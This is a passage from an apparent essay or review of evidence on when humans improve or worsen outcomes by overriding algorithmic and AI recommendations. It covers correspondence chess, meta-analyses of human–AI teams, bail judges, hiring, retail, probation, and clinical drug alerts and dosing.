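| 34th (began December 2024), by August 2026 | about 57 of 105 | all | 0 |

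Human error produced even some of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final, as the chess blogger Tartajubow (2025) points out. Edwards took the title with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In the 33rd final, all ten wins followed the sudden death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). The ten players who received those points drew all their other games and now share the title. In the 2026 report, Tani writes that every finished game of the 34th final was "unfortunately" a draw. The unfinished games could still produce a winner, since hard-fought games tend to last longer.

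The ICCF has worried about draws since at least 2011, when its minutes listed them as a topic for discussion at its congress (ICCF, 2011). Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of drawn games at around 98 percent in many tournaments. In November 2025 thirteen strong players began a trial of a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, which splits the points 3–1 instead of 2–2 when one side finishes a drawn game with more material. The organisers of the 34th final also could not find 17 qualified people willing to play, so it started with only 15.

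The draws could hide large human contributions, because both sides have a person as well as an engine and the contributions could cancel out. *The future of chess* lists whether chess is a draw with best play as an unsolved question, but if it is, two teams that never make a losing mistake will draw every game, even if one understands the positions much better. The draws do show that whatever people still add is rarely enough to beat a competent centaur. They also suggest that people seldom do serious harm, since every player in the 33rd final could have overruled the engine on any move, and none of the overrides in the 126 drawn games lost a game.

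A better test would have the same engine play with and without a person, on equal hardware, from openings that give one side a real chance of winning, with each opening played from both sides. ICCF events have no engine-only entrants to compare with, though some events now use unbalanced openings. In a forum thread started by Uski (2025), *ICCF tries to value draws*, Harvey Williamson, who was playing in one such event, expected 99 percent of the games to be decisive. But if White wins from an opening no matter who plays White, the extra wins are no more useful than the draws were for comparing the players.

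Players say they still contribute mostly patience and research. Edwards's main remaining hope is to exploit small advantages through long manoeuvres behind a fixed pawn structure. In the 32nd final, Edwards spent dozens of moves inducing Sergey Osipov to advance one pawn by a single square. Forcing it another square forward would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. Edwards tried something else, but the game was drawn. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes opening research as joint work by person and engine, though ChessBase sells the databases that such players use.

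### A lasting contribution, or a period that ended?

One reading of this record is that people make a lasting contribution by doing things that an engine doesn't do by itself, such as preparing for a particular opponent, noticing when two engines disagree and deciding which line to analyse for another hour. These skills could remain useful as engines improve, since every engine can still analyse only some lines in the time it has. The opening results from 2014 and the win that Günes missed both fit this reading.

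The other reading is that centaurs did well for a few years, while engines had weaknesses that people could recognise, such as in blocked endings and long sacrifices, and declined as programmers fixed those weaknesses. In a 2020 post in the forum thread *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine* (2021), Uri Blass doubted that a strong correspondence player with a top engine could still score heavily against the same engine alone, but he allowed that this might once have been possible.

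The second reading fits the evidence better on replacing moves. Edwards's successful overrides date from before the neural-network engines, and Edwards, who had good reason to defend the human contribution, thinks little of it remains. The question is still open for preparation and directing analysis, but any benefit has become too small to show in results. Even at their best, centaurs are poor evidence that a weaker player should overrule a stronger one, because they succeeded mostly by getting more out of the engines.

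### Strong engines with weak partners

Centaurs choose when to rely on the engine. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a strong engine must share control with a much weaker player and cannot choose when. No people took part. The weak partner was Maia, an engine trained to imitate human players. This version imitated people rated 1100 on the website Lichess, who are better than only about a fifth of its players. The standard strong partner was a version of the engine Leela rated around 3050.

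Each team in a game has a strong and a weak partner. In the tag-team format, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it, and the partners can't consult each other. In hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with a piece of that type.

Hamade and colleagues built three strong partners meant to work well with Maia. The "expector" looks two moves ahead, one by each team, and averages over who might make them. The "attuned" engine is Leela with further training on games that Leela and Maia played as a team. The "tree" engine searches ahead using only Maia's own predictions and evaluations. Each joined Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The table gives their scores as percentages of the available points and, for comparison, the score when plain Maia took the strong partner's place.

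| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Tag-team version alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Attuned | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 |
| Tree | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Maia | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

By the Elo formula, the expector is about 315 points weaker than Leela in ordinary chess, but its tag team is about 120 points stronger than Leela's. The best move for a strong player can be a poor move for a team. Leela chooses moves as if it will also play the next ones, so it may enter a position that wins only with a precise continuation, and the coin may then give the move to Maia.

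In the games between these two teams, Leela lost an average of 1.16 percentage points of winning chance per move, and its partner, Maia, lost 4.21. So whenever the coin replaced Leela with Maia, the team lost about three extra points. Leela was also used to evaluate the moves, which probably makes its own moves look better than they were. The expector lost 1.37 points per move, slightly more than Leela, but its partner lost only 3.37.

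Part of that difference arose because the expector also steered the opposing Maia into mistakes. A version designed only to set such traps scored 62.5 percent, and one designed only to help its own partner scored 57 percent. A car or a hospital system has no opponent to trap, so 57 percent is the better guide to what adapting to a weaker partner might gain in other tasks.

In hand and brain, Leela's choice of piece sometimes led Maia to a much better move. At other times Maia moved the right type of piece to the wrong square, or moved the wrong knight, and did worse than if it had chosen freely. The guidance still helped overall, since Maia alone scored only 40 percent against the team of Leela and Maia. Nakamura has described the same problem in human games. When he is the brain and has a weaker partner as the hand, he often picks a second-best move that his partner is more likely to follow.

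The expector's adaptation depends on knowing its partner. Hamade and colleagues paired it with 23 models of individual Lichess players and had it predict their moves using a general Maia of similar rating. Its median score fell to 53.3 percent, though it still clearly beat Leela when paired with 18 of the 23. When its partner was a weakened version of Stockfish, about as strong as Maia but with a very different style, the expector scored only 44 percent, worse than if it had not adapted to its partner.

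## Overriding recommendations in courts, hiring and retail

A judge, a hiring manager or a shop's buyer may have information that the agent lacks, and may have goals that its score leaves out. In chess, the person and the engine have the same information and the same goal, which is to win. Overrides in courts, hiring and retail are therefore more likely to help than overrides in chess, but they are harder to evaluate.

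### The average over many experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and people did with the system. To compare accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

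| People with AI compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone, all experiments | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |

On average, people performed better with the AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation.

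One set of experiments in the sample shows the difference, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in each task. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, and people with the AI reached 69 percent. That was four percentage points below the AI alone, the net effect of all the answers on which people overrode it. If they overrode it on 20 reviews in every 100, they were right on 8 of those and wrong on 12. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone reached 81 percent and people with the AI reached 90 percent.

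Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. If we treat both tasks as yes-or-no questions with independent mistakes, overriding an agent that is right 73 percent of the time improves accuracy only when the evidence against its answer is more than 2.7 times as likely if the agent is wrong as if it is right. A person's disagreement alone gives a ratio of 1.2 for the people judging reviews and 4.3 for the people judging birds. But the people judging birds did better than the 81 percent they would have reached by overriding the AI in every disagreement, so they must also have deferred to it in many of the right places.

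These experiments provide only partial evidence about overrides. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the comparison with the AI alone captures the effect of departing from that input. But in a typical advice experiment nothing happens until the participant answers, whereas an override stops something that would otherwise go ahead. Participants can also depart from the advice without extra work, while a probation officer may have to write a justification and get a supervisor to approve it. Many participants are students or online workers who see the same picture or text as the AI, so they don't have the best reason for overriding a stronger agent, which is knowing something it doesn't.

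Newer AI systems have not removed the loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with a largely new set of 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% CI −0.52 to −0.18). That interval overlaps the earlier one, so the result does not show that the loss has grown. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because the analysis included only peer-reviewed experiments, most of the models were probably out of date by the time it was done.

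### Bail judges

Professionals making real decisions have experience, private information and something at stake. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. In deciding whom to release before trial, the judges could by law consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new offense.

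The agent was a points formula based on facts such as age, previous convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention for the 16 percent of defendants with the highest scores for new crime, and release for the others. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing generally took less than five minutes. They overrode 18 percent of the recommendations, detaining 12 percent of the people the formula recommended for release and releasing 54 percent of those it recommended for detention. Albright (2025) suggests that judges may expect less blame for a bad outcome if they followed a lenient recommendation.

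Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the court's shift schedule, which assigned similar defendants to different judges. Some judges released just over 70 percent of them and others more than 95 percent.

The researchers fitted a line through the 62 judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent, where the expected misconduct rate was 14.7 percent. Among the people the algorithm recommended releasing, about 84 percent of the total, the expected rate was 13.8 percent. That rate can be compared with the misconduct rate of a judge who releases 84 percent of defendants, and lower cutoffs allow the same comparison for stricter judges.

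Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, higher than if the algorithm had released the same share of people, which amounts to about 300 extra offences a year. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Sixty-nine percent of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. In the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90 and 10 percent figures and describe most judges' overrides as no better than random. The more detailed figures come from their 2023 working paper.

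The 69 percent estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all. The 90 percent estimate has a standard error of 6 points.

It may seem odd that a judge could do worse than chance. But 15.9 percent of the people whom the judges released committed misconduct, compared with an expected 14.7 percent if they had released everyone. Since they released 83 percent of defendants, the people they detained would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9 percent. This figure is fragile, because an error of one point in the 14.7 would move it by about six points. Still, it suggests that the judges were often detaining the wrong people. (Releasing everyone would have lowered the rate of misconduct among those released, but the number of people committing it would have risen, from about 13 to 15 in every 100 defendants.)

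### What the better judges did

The data were too noisy to assess each judge reliably, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm with all the others. Relative to the algorithm, the weaker group's decisions raised misconduct by 3.5 points, while the other judges' decisions lowered it by 1.5. A judge's results in the first half of the period predicted those in the second half fairly well, so the difference was not just luck.

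The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have told them apart. They also overrode it for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Experience, political party, a law degree and time as a prosecutor made no detectable difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

To find out where the difference came from, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts that the algorithm used. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges did better than their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The groups probably differed in how they used private information, meaning facts in the report that the algorithm did not use and anything else the judges knew.

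For example, the weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more likely to release people whose report noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. They also became stricter for a few shifts after a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, while the better judges hardly reacted. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less on race.

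Part of the better judges' advantage may come from improving defendants' behaviour rather than predicting it. They were 13 points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions, which may have kept people out of trouble. The method can't separate this effect from better prediction, because it assumes each defendant would behave the same after release whichever judge heard the case.

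The extrapolation seems fairly safe here, because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Angelova and colleagues also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff, and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the few defendants beyond that point. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without using the rota at all, that share could be anything from 0 to 98 percent, depending on what we assume about the people in jail. The extrapolation would be much less safe in a court where even the most lenient judge detained half the defendants.

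If judges elsewhere behave similarly, giving them a better algorithm may change little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI aids for judges and conclude that the aids have had modest or no effect on bail and sentencing decisions. They also point to large gaps in the evidence.

### Hiring against a test

Employers have a selective labels problem too, since nobody learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) compared managers who often overrode a test's recommendations with those who rarely did, using records from 15 firms hiring for the same low-skilled service job. The firms' identities and the exact job are confidential, but the job resembled data entry or call-centre work.

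The firms introduced an online test that rated 48 percent of applicants green, 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. Managers saw the colours but could still hire any applicant. New hires stayed about 25 percent longer once the test was in use. Longer stays matter to these firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and the first few weeks were paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a worse colour while an applicant with a better one went unhired. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. Hiring the yellow ahead of the three remaining greens makes three exceptions. The maximum possible was 19, from hiring both reds and one yellow, so the exception rate is 3 ÷ 19, or 16 percent. Dividing by the maximum keeps a manager from looking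 wilful just because few applicants were green. The average exception rate was 22 percent.

Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers hiring at the same location, those who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner, even after allowing for the test's colour ratings of the applicants. If managers made exceptions only when an interview revealed something the test missed, those who made more exceptions would have had more of this information and hired better workers. The researchers conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

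Frequent exceptions went with worse hiring, but the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without any, or that a ban would have been best. A manager who made only two exceptions in a year, both after outstanding interviews, could have been right both times.

The records also don't include job offers. If every green applicant turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire counts as an exception even though the manager followed the test. Green applicants may be more likely to refuse when the job is unattractive, and people who accept an unattractive job may leave sooner. Comparing managers at the same location removes much of this problem, but one manager could still have recruited in a worse month or for a worse shift.

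### A retailer that ignored some of its buyers' overrides

For *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) persuaded an American car parts retailer to follow its buyers' overrides in some stores and ignore them in others, chosen at random. The difference in profit between the two groups of stores directly measures the net effect of overriding, so they did not need to extrapolate or compare one manager with another.

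The retailer had a tool that forecast demand for each part in each store, using local car registrations, weather and sales history. It flagged parts that sold too poorly to be worth their shelf space. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations and kept those parts. The experiment lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

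Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77 percent less profitable. Overrides reduced profit on mature parts and parts with declining sales, which made up most of the stock, but raised it by more than 23 percent on new parts whose sales were still growing.

This is probably because the tool has little sales history for a new part. Owners usually take cars under warranty to a dealer for repairs, so an independent retailer sees few early sales. Dealers buy their parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers know which parts are starting to fail. The retailer's buyers talk to the manufacturers regularly, but the tool has no access to these conversations. This private information is especially useful because it concerns the cases in which the tool is weakest.

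A large gain on a small share of products can be outweighed by losses on the rest. If new parts would have earned a tenth of the profit without overrides, a 23 percent gain on them would add 2.3 percentage points to the total. Overrides on the other parts would then have had to subtract about 8 points to produce the overall loss. Buyers who remembered the successful new parts would conclude that their knowledge was useful, but a manager who looked only at the total would conclude that they knew nothing useful.

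### Probation and parole officers

An override by a probation officer is harder to evaluate than one by a shop buyer, because the officer's decision can change the behaviour that the score is meant to predict. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. A formula with 15 factors placed each person in one of four risk levels, which determined how closely an officer would supervise them. Officers changed the level for 10.6 percent of people, nearly always upwards.

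Almost half of these overrides followed a policy that usually put people convicted of sex offences straight into the highest level. Such a policy is more like a second formula than a judgment about an individual. The other 13,228 overrides were discretionary, and officers had to give reasons for them, so they are better evidence about officers. The table shows how many people in this discretionary group were arrested again within two years, grouped first by the formula's level and then by the officer's.

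| Risk level | Rearrested, by formula's level | Rearrested, by officer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% of 6,851 people | 9.7% of 175 people |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% of 4,426 people | 7.6% of 5,169 people |
| Moderate | 29.3% of 1,919 people | 18.1% of 3,731 people |
| High | 18.8% of 32 people | 21.7% of 4,153 people |

The formula's levels separate people better, apart from its tiny high-risk group. Cohen and colleagues summarise this with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher risk level than one who wasn't, counting ties as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC fell from 0.67 for the formula's levels to 0.63 for the officers', and from 0.66 to 0.51 for the sex-offence overrides. The officers' most common reason for a discretionary override was drug or alcohol abuse, which the formula already included, so they may often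 have counted the same fact twice.

Another possible explanation is that closer supervision, which was the reason officers moved people up, prevented arrests and made the higher levels look less dangerous than they were. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15 percent under both sets of levels. But both sets contain the same 13,228 people, so the overall rate would have been the same whatever effect supervision had.

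Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found evidence that parole officers can reduce reoffending by overriding an algorithm's recommendations. They studied parolees in Georgia whose scores were close to a cutoff between supervision levels, and relied on the random assignment of officers to parolees. When officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended, fewer parolees were arrested over the next three years. Choosing lighter supervision had no significant effect.

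Judged by arrests, the harsher overrides in Georgia helped, but it is less clear whether the officers chose the right people. Closer supervision might have helped anyone with a similar score, in which case Georgia could have achieved as much by lowering the cutoff. To show that the officers had useful private information, we would need to know that the parolees they picked benefited more than others with the same scores would have. Powell also works for the department whose officers the study evaluates.

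The federal and Georgia findings are compatible because an officer can make a risk score less accurate and still prevent some arrests by supervising more people closely. But closer supervision takes up officers' time, which an arrest count doesn't measure.

### Goals that the score leaves out

The main objection to this evidence is that people may override an agent because they want something it was not built to pursue. A judge might release a high-risk defendant who is the only carer for three children. If the defendant then misses a court date, the release would count as a bad prediction in a study of misconduct, although the judge may have predicted the risk correctly and accepted it. The Swedish caseworkers may have had a similar reason for giving support places to people the algorithm had not chosen.

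The objection is weakest in laboratory experiments, where a participant's only job is usually to get the answer right. It is stronger in court. Bail judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied might have pursued other goals even though the law did not allow it.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a preference for releasing more or fewer people does not bias the comparison. To allow for judges who may care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, they also weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, and 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only new arrests for violent crimes.

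Racial fairness doesn't explain the losses either. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm in release rates between white and non-white defendants of equal risk. But more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if judges had given up accuracy for fairness.

Mercy is harder to test. Mercy for reasons unrelated to risk would make a judge's choices closer to random, but not worse than random. To do worse than random on average, a judge has to favour people who are riskier than they seem. Leniency towards the young could have that effect, since many people think young defendants are less to blame, but they tend to be more likely to reoffend. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared judges with the algorithm separately among defendants of similar age, and did the same for race, education and the seriousness of the charge.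 In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. These comparisons can't detect mercy shown for other reasons, such as the three children.

Hoffman and colleagues considered whether managers had accepted shorter service in return for more productive workers. For about a quarter of the hires, they had data on output per hour, such as calls handled. Managers who made more exceptions did not get higher output. The staff worked alone on a single task, so better teamwork is unlikely to have been an unmeasured benefit. But a manager could have given someone a second chance, or hired a friend's cousin, without affecting output or length of service. A firm would probably object to hiring the cousin but might accept giving someone a second chance.

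In the car-parts experiment, Kesavan and Kushwaha measured profit, which the retailer and its buyers presumably both wanted. If this measure left something out, it was most plausibly goodwill. A customer who can't find an obscure part may shop elsewhere for years, and a 12-month trial would miss most of that loss. Goodwill is less able to explain the gain on new parts, which appeared within the year.

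Probation officers may care more about a few very serious crimes than about arrests in general. That would be a good reason to supervise more people closely, but not to pick them less accurately than the formula does, unless the formula is poor at predicting those crimes. Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier study of 388 young offenders in Canada, in which professional overrides made the risk levels worse at predicting violent and sexual reoffending, as well as other kinds.

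Sentencing is harder still to assess because judges may lawfully consider punishment and blame as well as future risk, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their method would be hard to apply there. A judge who gives a nineteen-year-old a shorter sentence than the risk score suggests may have misjudged the danger, or may have thought that someone that young deserved less punishment. The reoffending figures would be the same in both cases.

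## Clinicians overriding alerts, doses and diagnoses

Clinicians override both agents that are better than they are and agents that are much worse. Most drug-safety alerts warn of a danger that the prescriber can rule out in seconds, so overriding nine in ten of them may be good practice. Overriding dose recommendations that often would probably be dangerous, because simple rules for adjusting a dose tend to do better than unaided staff. Recent language models have also diagnosed written cases better than the doctors who took the same tests.

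### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, the ordering system compares it with the allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function in the patient's record. If it finds a combination on its list of hazards, it displays a warning. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning, usually by picking a reason from a menu. The matching is crude, so a recorded penicillin allergy can trigger a warning even if the patient has since taken penicillin without trouble.

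In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that prescribers overrode 46 to 96 percent of alerts. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses read the patient's chart, checked the prescriber's reason against guidelines and decided whether it was acceptable. They judged 29 to 100 percent of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Reviewers of the same override nearly always agreed, which shows only that they applied the criteria consistently. Their ratings don't measure patient outcomes, since a patient can still be harmed after an appropriate override and often isn't harmed after an inappropriate one.

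The override rate is a poor guide to how many overrides are mistaken. In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues (2014), which Poly and colleagues include, prescribers overrode 77 percent of allergy alerts and 78 percent of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers approved 92 percent of the allergy overrides but only 12 percent of the kidney ones, so prescribers had wrongly dismissed about 6 in every 100 allergy alerts and 69 in every 100 kidney alerts. In a later intensive care study, however, staff overrode 97 percent of kidney alerts, and reviewers approved 87.5 percent of those overrides.

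A very high override rate can be right when most alerts are false. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts for interactions classed as very severe at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88 percent of them. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of the overrides they reviewed.

About 97 percent of overrides were correct, if we count an override as mistaken whenever a pharmacist recommended a change. At that rate, overrides do more good than harm unless a mistaken one does over 30 times as much harm as a correct one does good (0.968 ÷ 0.032). The ratio could be that high for an interaction that could kill someone. But heeding all of those alerts would have meant changing about 30 sound prescriptions for each one that needed it. The pharmacists' review was a less disruptive way to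 find the dangerous prescriptions, and prescribers accepted 79 percent of the changes the pharmacists recommended.

Almost half of the alerts at that hospital came from one pair of blood thinners, a tablet and an injection. The system checked for overlapping drugs over too long a period, so it presumably flagged many patients who had stopped one drug before starting the other. It also didn't use measurements, such as the heart's electrical timing, that would have shown whether a patient was at risk.

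Some clinicians who override a drug alert keep the drug but say they will follow part of the advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts. In 60 percent of these overrides, the doctor's reason was that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. Primary care prescribers gave the same two reasons for 61 percent of the overrides in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013). Reviewers still considered 158 of that study's 496 overrides inappropriate, most often because the combination could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or a dangerous excess of serotonin.

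Only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for harm from the drugs, and all five reported more of it after inappropriate overrides. In one, there were 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. We can't conclude that heeding the alerts would have prevented the roughly 14 extra events per 100, because reviewers are more likely to call an override inappropriate when the patient is at high risk, and such patients might have had more adverse events on any drug. Still, a sixfold difference suggests that the reviewers identified overrides that were more dangerous.

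False alerts can also make true ones easier to miss. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that clinicians who see enough false alerts may start overriding alerts by habit.

### Insulin and warfarin doses

Staff override insulin software far less often than drug alerts, and most of their major overrides may be unnecessary. Many intensive care patients receive insulin continuously, and a program can calculate each new rate from their blood sugar readings. In the LOGIC-2 trial, a program guided insulin doses for 777 patients, while nurses directed the doses in a comparison group. Staff made 240 minor and 147 major overrides of the program, or fewer than 2 for every 100 blood sugar measurements, according to *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*.

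The researchers considered only 14 of the 147 major overrides justified, and staff made only two of those to avoid dangerously low blood sugar. If "justified" means that the program was wrong, override precision was under 10 percent. But that figure depends on the researchers' judgment of each decision, because nobody could observe what the patient's blood sugar would have been at the program's rate. The overrides were too rare to have much effect on average blood sugar control.

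When nurses change a recommended insulin rate, they usually lower it. In *Glucose control in intensive care*, staff in two European units rejected 59 of a program's 3,285 recommendations and lowered the rate in 54 of those cases. Sometimes they did so only because the proposed rate made them uneasy. One nurse, for example, gave 5 units an hour when the program had proposed 15.

Nurses' unease about the program's insulin rates may be reasonable even if the program is usually right. Too much insulin can quickly cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar, while a few hours of slightly high blood sugar usually do little harm. A nurse who lowers the rate can therefore be wrong more than half the time and still do no net harm.

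The next blood glucose reading also limits the harm from a mistake. In *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control*, nurses changed 23 of 194 recommended treatments, and 15 of the changes were reductions. For one patient, the protocol recommended 3.5 units of insulin an hour for two hours, but the nurse gave 1.5 units an hour for one hour. If that was too little, the protocol could correct the rate an hour later.

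The results of a warfarin dosing decision take much longer to appear. Warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents strokes but can cause severe bleeding. Staff adjust the weekly dose using the INR, a blood test of how slowly the blood clots. The target is 2 to 3 for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Clinicians in the RE-LY trial, which compared warfarin with the newer drug dabigatran, could use a simple rule that kept the dose the same when the INR was in range and otherwise changed it by 10 to 15 percent.

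Van Spall and colleagues (2012), in *Variation in warfarin dose adjustment practice*, analysed the doses of 6,022 RE-LY patients at 912 centres in 44 countries. For each 10-point rise in the percentage of a centre's doses that agreed with a dosing rule, patients spent about 6 percentage points more time in the target clotting range. They also had 8 percent fewer strokes, other dangerous clots and major bleeds combined (95 percent confidence interval from 15 percent fewer to no difference). The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had consulted the rule, so doses that differed from it weren't necessarily overrides.

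Clinicians departed from the rule in both directions. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (Petch, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the trial with a similar rule. When the INR was below 1.5, which is much too low, the rule called for a 15 percent increase. Clinicians left the dose unchanged in 32 percent of these cases and raised it by more than 20 percent in another 36 percent.

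Patients who are hard to treat could produce the same association. A patient whose INR swings for some other reason spends less time in range and gives staff more occasions to depart from the rule, whereas following the rule for a stable patient mostly means leaving the dose unchanged. Both analyses compared whole centres and adjusted for patients' recorded characteristics, which reduces this problem but can't account for unrecorded differences.

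Petch and colleagues had a better test because RE-LY had randomly assigned patients to warfarin or dabigatran. Centres with sicker patients or worse general care should have had more strokes and bleeds on either drug. For each 10-point rise in agreement with the dosing rule, the event rate fell by about 10 percent among warfarin patients but by only 4 percent among dabigatran patients, a drop that could easily be chance. Sicker patients are therefore unlikely to explain the whole association.

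They could still explain part of it, since the difference between the two estimates is small enough that it might be due to chance. The test also doesn't account for anything that makes warfarin in particular hard to manage, such as a changeable diet.

Clinicians might have departed from the rule because they knew more about the patient than an INR and a dose. Petch and colleagues also trained a dosing program on data from 22,502 patients in three other trials. A version given patients' age, weight, other drugs and medical history did no better than one given only their INRs and doses. Those facts, at least, don't seem to be a good general reason for departing from the rule.

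### Deciding who should take a blood thinner

Early research on whether to prescribe warfarin at all found that doctors were wrong to depart from a guideline, but later research found that they may have been right. The guideline uses the CHADS2 score, which gives a patient with atrial fibrillation one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke. A higher score makes a stronger case for treatment.

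Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied about 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the US Veterans Health Administration. They used the first mention of the guideline's score in each doctor's notes to establish when that doctor knew about it. Even after that, doctors departed from the guideline in more than 40 percent of cases.

The researchers used data from eight randomised trials to predict how much warfarin would reduce each patient's risk of stroke. Doctors treated 49.8 percent of patients and prevented 49.4 percent of the strokes that treating everyone would have prevented, about as well as if they had chosen patients at random. Treating the same number of patients, starting with those who had the highest scores, would have prevented 56.3 percent, or 14 percent more strokes than the doctors prevented. A more detailed rule based on the trial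 data would have prevented 22 percent more.

One explanation is that the doctors were sparing frail patients. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by reallocating treatment only among patients with a similar predicted risk of death, and the gain from the more detailed rule was still 19 percent. Frailty of that kind explains little of the loss. The estimates of warfarin's benefit came from randomised trials, so doctors' reluctance to treat sicker patients didn't distort them.

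But patients with the same risk of death can have very different risks of bleeding. The calculation in effect treated the extra bleeding from warfarin as equal for everyone, because the trials hadn't shown otherwise. *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025) considered what would happen if it varied between patients. The veterans had a higher underlying risk of bleeding than the trial patients, about 5 percent compared with 2.7 percent. The veterans with the most to gain from warfarin also tended to be those most likely to bleed.

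Suppose, for example, that warfarin would prevent 6 strokes per 100 high-scoring patients, whose underlying risk of bleeding is 10 percent, and 3 strokes per 100 low-scoring patients, whose risk is 2 percent. In the 2022 estimates, warfarin caused an average of about 1.9 bleeds per 100 patients, or 37 percent of the veterans' underlying risk. The table shows how many strokes each group would avoid per bleed caused.

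| Extra bleeding from warfarin | High-scoring patients | Low-scoring patients |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 6 ÷ 1.9 = 3.2 | 3 ÷ 1.9 = 1.6 |
| In proportion to underlying risk | 6 ÷ 3.7 = 1.6 | 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4.0 |

If the extra bleeding is the same for everyone, doctors should treat the high-scoring patients first, as the guideline recommends. If it rises in proportion to the underlying risk, they should start with the low-scoring patients.

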